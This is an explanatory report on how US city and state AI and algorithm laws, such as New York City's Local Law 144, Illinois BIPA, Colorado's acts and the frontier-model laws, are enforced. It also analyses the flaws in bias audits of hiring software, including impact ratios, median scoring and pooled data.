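# What city and state algorithm laws reveal about enforcing AI rules

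## The laws and the steps of enforcement

American cities and states have regulated artificial intelligence ahead of Congress. Their laws cover software that ranks job applicants, scanners that read fingerprints and faces, automated decisions about loans and housing, and the training of the most capable AI models. Seven of these laws, passed between 2008 and 2026, provide early evidence on how AI rules work once somebody has to enforce them.

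New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. The employer must also post the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an early field study of the law, calls it the first in the world to require such audits of commercial products.

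Illinois's older Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to give notice and get consent before it collects biometric data such as a fingerprint or a face scan. People can enforce the law in court by suing a company that takes their data unlawfully. In August 2024 the state reduced the potential damages, as the law firm Tucker Ellis described in *Illinois Limits Potential Damages under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2024).

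Colorado has passed two laws on automated decisions. The first, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, as the National Law Review reported. Developers are the companies that build the systems, and deployers are the organisations that use them on people, such as banks and employers. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which relies on notices and explanations.

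The newest group of laws covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), New York's RAISE Act (amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) share nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws define "deploy" as releasing a model to outsiders, so the deployer is usually the developer.

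| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use an AEDT | Yearly independent bias audit, public results, notice to candidates | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | $1,500 per violation per day | In force since July 2023 |
| Illinois BIPA | Private entities that collect biometric data | Notice and consent | Any affected person, by lawsuit | $5,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | In force; amended August 2024 |
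| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | State attorney general | $20,000 per violation | Court order suspends enforcement; replacement due January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of software that materially influences decisions on jobs, credit, housing and similar matters | Documentation for deployers; notice, explanation and human review for consumers | State attorney general | $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to fix the problem | Due to apply January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
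| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration with the state | State attorney general; Department of Financial Services for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
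| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general; state emergency management agency for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Enacted; registration starts in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

The penalty column includes both civil penalties and statutory damages. A government body recovers a civil penalty from a violator without a criminal prosecution. Statutory damages go to the injured person. The legislature fixes an amount per violation, and the violator owes it even if nobody can prove a financial loss. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, the section of BIPA on lawsuits, sets damages of at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and at least $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus the winner's legal fees.

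That section creates a private right of action, which lets affected people sue without waiting for a government body. None of the other six laws gives one to the public at large. The law firm Wilson Sonsini has pointed out that the frontier laws differ slightly on this. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits. California lets only its attorney general seek the law's civil penalties but does not expressly bar private suits, and it lets safety staff sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

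### Why states and cities act first

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the states a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare. A state therefore needs no specific authority to regulate AI, and Congress has passed no general AI statute that would block it. States can also enforce AI rules through existing laws. Colorado added its AI rules to its Consumer Protection Act and made a violation a deceptive trade practice, so the Act's $20,000 ceiling applies.

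Once one state has acted, others copy it. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its act to match, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Illinois also modeled its law on California's. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring read the three laws as covering any developer whose models users in those states can access, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

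The federal government can still undo much of this through preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law, or of local law by state law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not displace any state law by itself. That requires a conflicting federal statute or valid regulation, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. California's drafters planned for preemption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

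A city has only the powers its state grants, and it can use them only within its own territory. New York City can regulate local employers but, as Wright and colleagues note, not software companies based elsewhere. Most employers lease their hiring tools from such companies, so Local Law 144 places every duty on the employer, even though neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can usually see the vendor's training data or how the tool works internally.

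States can also bar cities from regulating a subject. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois went further and made the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago could not pass a frontier safety ordinance.

### From statute to penalty

A company has reason to fear one of these laws only if six conditions hold:

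1. The law takes effect.
2. Someone can identify the parties it covers.
3. Those parties produce information about what they do.
4. Someone checks that information.
5. Someone has the power to punish a violation.
6. The punishment outweighs the gain from breaking the law.

A failure at any point weakens or cancels everything after it, however strict the later provisions look.

Only three of the seven laws were in force and enforceable in December 2026: Local Law 144, BIPA and SB 53. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). After xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued over Colorado's law, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to start investigations or enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The order also covers the replacement act (Davis Wright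 Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Enforcement was still on hold in October, while the state prepared for 2027 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

Those preparations consist largely of rulemaking, in which an agency or official writes binding, detailed rules under authority granted by a statute. This takes time. New York City's department went through two rounds of drafts and public comment and postponed the start date twice, so employers first had to comply about a year and a half after the law was enacted. Rulemaking can also determine who wins later disputes. Colorado's attorney general may specify when software "materially influences" a decision, and all of SB 26-189 depends on that phrase.

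The frontier laws use computing power and revenue to define which developers they cover, but a developer knows its own training figures before anyone else does. SB 53 therefore directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, aiming for ones that outsiders can verify. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register and will publish a list of those that have; failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Local Law 144 has no register, and whether it applies depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score internally. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was never covered by it, a situation that Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

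Under nearly all of these laws, the regulated company produces the evidence that others would use against it. BIPA is a partial exception, because a worker who puts a finger on a scanner knows that the employer took a print and whether anyone asked for consent, while a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. This matters because, according to economic research cited by Wright and colleagues, firms publish what they find about themselves when they lose less by publishing than by keeping quiet. An audit that shows a racial gap in hiring could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit, so some employers have good reason not to run one.

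Checking requires staff. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), an estimate by the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, provides for 0.4 of one lawyer's post for one year to write the rules, and no additional staff afterwards. The attorney general's office is to handle AI complaints alongside all other consumer complaints, using its existing resources. The analysts assume that companies will obey the law and that few cases will follow. New York and Illinois instead charge large frontier AI developers for the cost of administering their laws. This secures money for an office, but the office may still not find people who can judge a safety framework.

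The power to punish may also come with conditions. In Colorado, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally notify the company and can sue only if it has not fixed the problem within 60 days. Companies that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly lose that protection, and the provision expires at the start of 2030.

### The expected penalty

The last condition has a simple mathematical form, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Let p be the probability that a violator is caught and punished, F the size of the penalty, and S what the violator saves or gains by breaking the law. The expected penalty is p × F, and the law deters a company that cares only about money if

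p × F > S.

The probability p combines the chances of success at several of the earlier steps. Suppose an agency has an even chance of learning that a company is covered, an even chance of then noticing the violation, and an even chance of then winning the case. Then p is one in eight, and a $1 million penalty has an expected value of $125,000.

Local Law 144 illustrates deterrence with small penalties. One violation that continues for a full year at the top rate of $1,500 a day costs $547,500, the theoretical maximum that Wright and colleagues give. If skipping the audit saves an employer $50,000 (an invented figure), the law deters only when the probability of a penalty, p, exceeds about 9%. At the lowest rate of $500 a day, p has to exceed 27%. These figures assume one violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. The savings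 from noncompliance, S, may also be far larger than an auditor's fee. An employer that fears an audit would expose it to a $1 million discrimination claim saves more by not complying than the city could collect for that one violation, even if detection were certain.

BIPA raises p by letting every affected person sue, and it raises F by allowing damages for each person. An employer that negligently takes fingerprints from 2,000 workers without consent faces $2 million in statutory damages, or $10 million if it acted recklessly. Since the 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation with at most one recovery, according to the text on FindLaw.

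Colorado's cure period has the opposite effect. If a company did not know it was breaking the law and fixes the violation within 60 days of the notice, F is zero, so the expected penalty is zero whatever the value of p. Waiting for the notice is then cheaper than complying early, at least until 2030, though a company that waits deliberately risks losing the right to cure.

Under the frontier laws, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue (about $1.4 million) for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. On the penalty alone, a developer that gains more than $1 million from a single first violation comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a public case could drive away customers or staff, but the formula leaves out such losses unless someone adds them to F. It also assumes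 that a company knows the law and weighs the penalty against the gain. Some firms comply because their customers insist on it, and others break rules they have never heard of.

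## Who decides whether a company is covered

Under Local Law 144, each employer decides for itself whether its hiring software is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The law's text, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, covers such software only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. It lists exceptions, such as spreadsheets and junk email filters, but does not define how much assistance is substantial. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to settle that by rule.

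### The city's definition

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets one condition on how the software works and another on how it is used. To meet the first, the software must make a prediction about candidates or sort them into groups, and a computer must have determined, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much. The law doesn't cover a points system that a manager wrote by hand or software that only transcribes interviews.

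The condition about use is harder to apply. Software substantially assists or replaces human judgment only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

1. relies on it alone;
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion; or
3. uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives examples of three ways an employer can use the output of résumé-screening software. An employer relies on the output alone if the software determines who gets an interview. It gives the output the most weight if people and software both score applicants and the software's score counts for more. It uses the output to overrule people if recruiters pick ten applicants to interview and the software then removes those who are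 not a "good fit".

New York City's law covers early screening as well as the final choice, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. It does not cover searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

Because the definition depends on how software is used, two employers with identical software can have different legal duties. Suppose two firms hiring for New York offices license the same résumé-scoring product. Each takes a weighted average of the software's score, a recruiter's rating and a skills test, all out of 100, and interviews anyone who gets at least 70. The first firm gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the other two criteria 30% each, while the second weights all three equally.

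A candidate gets 80 from the recruiter, 80 on the skills test and 30 from the software. Her average is 60 at the first firm and about 63 at the second, so neither interviews her. Both would have interviewed her if the software had also given her 80, but only the first firm used an AEDT, so the second has no obligations to her under Local Law 144.

The rule compares the software's weight with that of each other criterion, which produces odd results. A score that counts for 34% of a decision meets the definition if two other criteria count for 33% each, but a score that counts for 49% does not if a recruiter's rating counts for 51%.

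Many hiring managers never assign percentages, so the "weight" of a score may be only the employer's description of how its staff decide. Consumer Reports, which took part in the fieldwork described below, points out in *New Research* that a manager might pay most attention to the software's output, and that it is unclear how anyone would find out. The department advises employers to record how they used each tool and what other methods they used to judge candidates, which would be useful evidence, although it would come from the employers themselves.

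### Why the duty falls on employers

The first version of the bill would have banned the sale of any hiring tool without a bias audit in the past year and required sellers to include a yearly audit service at no extra cost, according to the official summary quoted by the Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group that wrote to the council about the bill. The version that passed instead prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an unaudited tool. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, and its customers may be able to rely on that audit, but the employer is responsible if there is no valid audit.

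One reason for this choice is that a city has limited power over companies based elsewhere. Another, according to *Null Compliance*, is that employment discrimination law focuses on the moment when an employer judges an applicant, and a software company is not usually directly responsible for that judgment. A duty on vendors would also fit badly with the final definition, because the same product can be an AEDT at one customer and not at another, so a vendor could not tell from the product alone whether the law applied.

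### What job seekers could find in 2023

Wright and colleagues tested the law in the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 students from a class at Cornell University and trained them for an hour. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for bias audit reports and for transparency notices, which tell candidates that the employer uses an AEDT.

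The researchers asked the students to record anything that might qualify, then checked each find. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports turned out to be audit reports. After the checks, the team had this count:

| Employers | Searched | Audit reports | Transparency notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
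| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The employers with New York jobs are the more informative group because notices usually appear alongside a job posting. A covered employer must provide both documents, but the team found both at only 11 employers. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The team then asked the employers whether it had missed anything. It sent 387 emails in the second round, and 26 employers completed the survey. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. The other three said it applied in some way, and two of them supplied an audit report. One company said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs.

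The employers classified themselves, and nobody checked whether the 23 were right. Only about 7% of the employers who were emailed completed the survey, and an employer that was withholding an audit had little reason to reply.

The sample has limits too. The researchers started with 568 employers that, according to Cornell's careers office, had hired the university's recent graduates. They added employers from a pilot study and the country's top 100 internship providers, removed companies that had no US presence or were far from New York, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. Cornell graduates mostly go into professional jobs, so the results may not hold for shops, warehouses or restaurants, where hiring software and disclosure could look quite different.

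Including the pilot employers may also have raised the count. The pilot had collected audit reports from 14 employers. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them on average. Many of the 18 reports could then have come from employers the team already knew had published one, and the share among comparable employers in general would be lower than 5%.

### Null compliance

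It is tempting to read 18 reports from 391 employers as a compliance rate of 5%. Wright and colleagues reject that reading, because a missing report does not prove a violation. Null compliance describes what the public knows about an employer. The employer itself either complies or does not. The researchers give seven possible explanations for a missing document:

1. The employer does not use an AEDT.
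2. It uses one but does not know about the law.
3. It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover its system.
4. It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
5. It has had an audit but keeps the results private to reduce its legal risk.
6. It has had an audit and sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
7. It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

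Only some of these are lawful. An employer without an AEDT has done nothing wrong, but one that keeps using a covered tool while it looks for an auditor is breaking the law, as is one that uses the tool and withholds the audit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some of their clients had withheld audits. An employer may send the notice by email, so a missing notice can be lawful, but the audit summary must be available through the employer's website. The rule also requires the summary to be "clear and conspicuous", so an employer that published everything may still be in violation if the summary is hard to find.

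The true compliance rate is the share of covered employers that comply, but nobody outside the companies knows how many are covered. If the law covered all 391 employers, the 18 that published an audit would make up 4.6% of those covered. If it covered only 36, the figure would be 50%, and if it covered only the 18 that published, it would be 100%.

The count of 18 is also uncertain. Students may have missed reports, and some employers may have published them without needing to. For example, one posted an audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. The fieldwork shows that a motivated job seeker would rarely find an audit, but it can't show how many employers broke the law.

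Wright and colleagues propose defining an AEDT by what it does, so that the law would apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. Both firms in the example above would then need an audit, and an outsider who knew which product a firm used could usually tell that the law applied. The proposal has a drawback, which the researchers acknowledge in part. The present definition may encourage employers to rely less on software, since doing so frees them from the audit. A definition based on function would remove that incentive and impose the same duties on employers that barely look at the score.

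### Other tests for coverage

Colorado and the states with frontier laws chose different triggers, and these vary in how much an outsider can check.

| Law | What brings a company under the law | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other, or overrules other conclusions | Sometimes which software an employer uses, but not how it weighs the output |
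| Colorado SB 24-205 | The output assists a decision and could change its outcome | Partly, from what the product does |
| Colorado SB 26-189, deployers | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Very little, unless state rules add visible indicators |
| Colorado SB 26-189, developers | The product was marketed, configured or sold to influence such decisions | Advertising and public documentation, but not private contracts |
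| Frontier laws | Training used more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Estimates of computing power; revenue, if the company publishes it |

Colorado's tests are based on whether the software influences a decision, regardless of how it compares with each other criterion. Under the first law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI output was a "substantial factor" if it helped make a decision and could alter the outcome. The replacement law's test is whether the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Either test would probably cover both firms in the hiring example, because the software's score changed the outcome from an interview to a rejection.

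Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's new test covers more than the old one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new threshold may be lower, since a "non-de minimis" factor sounds smaller than a "substantial" one. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins calls the new standard higher, and the law firm ZwillGen emphasises that the output must actually affect the outcome. The statutory text supports Ogletree Deakins, because the new law requires an actual effect on the decision, while the old law's definition of "substantial factor" required only the capacity to change it.

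It is also harder to prove that a product's score changed a decision than that it could have. An expert could judge what the score is capable of from the product's design, but proving that it changed a decision requires knowing what the company would have decided without it.

Colorado's attorney general can reduce this difficulty through his rules on material influence. The Colorado General Assembly allowed him to include "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators" in them. A presumption treats a disputed point as established once someone proves a simpler fact, unless the other side shows otherwise. For example, if the rules presumed that a tool that ranks applicants has a material influence, the company would have to produce evidence that the ranking had little influence.

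The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules in August 2026 and asked for comments on when a presumption should apply, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the state to keep the presumption narrow by limiting it to the statutory standard (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

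Outsiders can more easily tell whether Colorado's law covers a software developer. A developer must give its customers documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product to influence the kinds of decisions the law covers. A sales page advertising software that ranks job applicants is public evidence of that purpose. But a developer could advertise its product in vague terms and agree on a specific use with each customer in a private contract, which outsiders would not see.

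The frontier laws replace these judgments with numerical thresholds, but outsiders may not know the figures needed to apply them. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

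Anyone can count the parameters of a model that its developer releases for download, but the amount of training data may remain secret. If customers can use a model only through the developer's own service, both figures may be secret. Outsiders can therefore judge with some confidence whether a very large or very small model is above the legal threshold, but not whether a model near the threshold is.

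Revenue is easier to check because listed companies publish accounts. Private companies often do not, but the uncertainty matters only for a developer with revenue near $500 million. A developer missing from New York's or Illinois's public register could still be too small to register or could have failed to file. An investigator with access to the developer's training records and accounts could calculate whether it is covered. In New York City, an investigator with full access to an employer's files might still have to judge how much a score influenced a recruiter.

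## What the required audits measure and what they contain

An employer that accepts that Local Law 144 covers its software must publish a summary of its bias audit. The summary is mostly tables of one statistic, the impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours applicants from different groups.

### The impact ratio

If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

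- men: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1
- women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for every combination of sex and race, so one tool can have up to 23 ratios. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate results for sex and race. For example, a tool might select 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. The ratios by sex and by race would all be 1, but white women and Black men would each have a ratio of 0.67.

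The city took its categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to abolish that report. If it does, the city's rule will refer to a form that employers no longer file, and the city may have to write its own list.

Since 1978, federal agencies have used a four-fifths rule. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8. With one fewer woman selected, it would fall below the threshold, to 0.78.

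A ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that its procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. A ratio of 1 does not prove that the software chooses well either, since a tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 if enough people applied. Drawing on their work at Eticas.ai, a company that sells bias audits, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that equal selection rates do not show that a model evaluates qualifications accurately or that it avoids stand-ins for race, such as the languages an applicant speaks.

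Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose audit reports a ratio of 0.5 satisfies the audit requirement by publishing the result, and can keep using the tool under this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. Local Law 144 requires companies only to measure and publish, although some journalists wrote in 2023 that companies would have to prove their hiring software was not sexist or racist.

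The ratio also describes one step in a longer process, and a single comparison can miss gaps. In *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. When the paper broke the process into stages and types of job, it found shortlisting ratios of 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. *Applied and Filtered* is only partly right to argue that an audit under the New York law would have missed these gaps. A New York audit measures the step at which the software acts, so it would cover shortlisting if the software drew up the shortlist, though it would not have to separate full-time jobs from part-time ones.

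### Scores and the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. Without a cut-off, there is no selection rate to compare, so the city's first draft of the rule compared the groups' average scores. The final rule uses the median score of all applicants instead. The auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median, then divides each share by the highest one. This is equivalent to assuming that the employer advances the top-scoring half of all applicants.

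An employer with 1,000 applicants and time for 50 interviews will use a much higher cut-off, where the groups may compare quite differently. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) constructed three examples of this in *Local Law 144*. They work at Holistic AI, another company that audits hiring tools.

In the simplest example, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The table shows a case where both distributions are bell-shaped, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 6 and 14.

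| Cut-off | Clustered group above it | Spread-out group above it | Lower share divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |

The audit would report a ratio of 1 for both groups. An employer that interviewed everyone scoring above 60 would select people from the spread-out group at five times the rate of the clustered group, while an employer with a cut-off of 40 would favour the clustered group.

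The other two examples use distributions with two peaks. In one, a group's scores centre on 50 while the other group's split into clusters around 20 and 80. The median ratio is again 1, but a high cut-off would select mostly people from the split group, and a low one would reject mostly people from it. In the last example, both groups have a lower cluster around 30, but one group's upper cluster is around 70 and the other's is around 80. The median falls between the lower and upper clusters, so about half of each group passes. A cut-off of 75 would strongly favour the group whose upper cluster is around 80.

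Filippi and colleagues chose these distributions to make the metric fail, so they also tested it on real scores. A recruitment company gave them data on 77,460 candidates whom ten models had scored from 0 to 100. The company used a cut-off of 50, so the researchers could compare the ratios at the median with those at the real cut-off for each model, by gender and by ethnicity.

In 16 of these 20 comparisons, the two methods agreed about which groups fell below 0.8. In three, a group fell below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. In one of those three, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off; in another, the ratios were 0.80 and 0.79. In the remaining comparison, Asian candidates had a ratio just under 0.80 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off.

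The median metric therefore worked reasonably well for this company, whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale, but the data cannot show how it would work for an employer that interviews only the top few percent. The median metric was better than the average-score method in the city's first draft. In the model just mentioned, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.84 on average scores, 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the real cut-off, so the draft method would have missed a gap that the final one caught.

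Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off and reporting either the average ratio or the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. The average can look acceptable even when the ratio is below 0.8 at many cut-offs. For the candidates of two or more races, the average was 0.83, but the ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. The researchers recommend using the employer's actual cut-off where it is known, but Local Law 144 does not require this.

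### What employers and vendors published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The researchers came from several universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Because the city keeps no public collection, they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors.

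The search produced 44 reports from 31 organisations. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and the researchers counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit, for a total of 116. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
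| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| No identifiable auditor | 3.4% |

An audit may contain 20 or more ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to count it in the 53%, so that figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 5% chance of falling below 0.8 by luck, 64% of audits would have at least one that low. Real ratios are not independent, and the 5% is invented, but the calculation shows how easily a single low ratio can appear.

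Gerchick and colleagues also counted each breakdown separately, treating a tool's results by sex as one set and its results by race as another. Of these sets, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's rate. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

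The law requires employers to publish the date they first used a tool. Where that date is missing, a reader can't tell whether the employer had the tool audited before using it. Many reports also lacked a version number, so if a tool's ratios changed between 2023 and 2024, readers often couldn't tell whether the vendor had altered the software or different people had applied.

Some tables contained plain errors. In several, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, although all three figures appeared side by side. Rounding could explain some of these discrepancies but not all.

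A low ratio can even be good for a group. Two HackerRank tools, one for detecting plagiarism and one for analysing images, flag candidates instead of choosing them, so the "most selected" group is the one they flag most often. The researchers left these tools out of their analysis of ratios. A job seeker who found the audit would have to notice the reversal themselves, because the ratio doesn't show it.

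### Random scores, pooled data and duplicates

An auditor normally uses historical data, which records what happened when employers used the tool on real applicants. The rules allow test data, meaning any other data, if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found historical data in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%, and could not identify the type in the other 9%.

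At least one audit used scores that a random number generator had assigned to invented applicants, so its results cannot show anything about the tool. If every score comes from the same random process, about half of each group will score above the median, and all the ratios will approach 1 as the number of invented applicants grows. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

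An auditor may pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, so a large employer's results can hide a small one's. Suppose a large employer selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a small one selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The small employer's impact ratio for women is 0.4. The pooled rates are 500 of 1,000 for men and 470 of 1,000 for women, which gives a ratio of 0.94 that both employers could publish.

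Pooling data helps because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. According to *Null Compliance*, an employer that uses pooled data must also contribute its own. But Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's report came from that employer, and they point out that the share could be close to zero.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the law also does not limit the age of the data or require it to come from New York. The mix of groups in some published audits made them suspect that the data came from elsewhere. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. Some of the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports they replaced.

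Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. They could be legitimate if the audits used pooled data, but the reports did not make clear whether they did. Either way, the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent measurements.

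In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the law divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools for the same four employers, where the method of combining data sometimes produced a comparison group that did not have the highest rate. One other audit seems to have chosen its comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of applicants.

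The choice of comparison group can decide whether a ratio looks acceptable. For example, a small group might have a selection rate of 0.6, a large group 0.5 and a third group 0.42. If the auditor divides by 0.6, the third group's ratio is 0.70. If the auditor ignores the small group and divides by 0.5, the third group's ratio rises to 0.84. The small group's ratio, if the auditor reports it, is then 1.2.

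The city's rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected in 2023, auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The rule allows more omissions among the categories that combine race and sex. According to census figures quoted by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, women of two or more races make up 1.8% of New York's population, and men of two or more races make up 1.6%. If a tool's applicants resembled the city's population, an auditor would have to report a ratio for people of two or more races as a whole but could omit the separate ratios for women and men.

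Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exclusion because it leaves out people whom the law should protect. The city adopted it because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. If a group has four applicants, one decision changes its selection rate by 25 percentage points. But a group's share of applicants is a poor test of reliability. Two percent of 200 applicants is four people, while 2% of 100,000 is 2,000, more than enough for a useful calculation. A minimum number of applicants would address the problem more directly.

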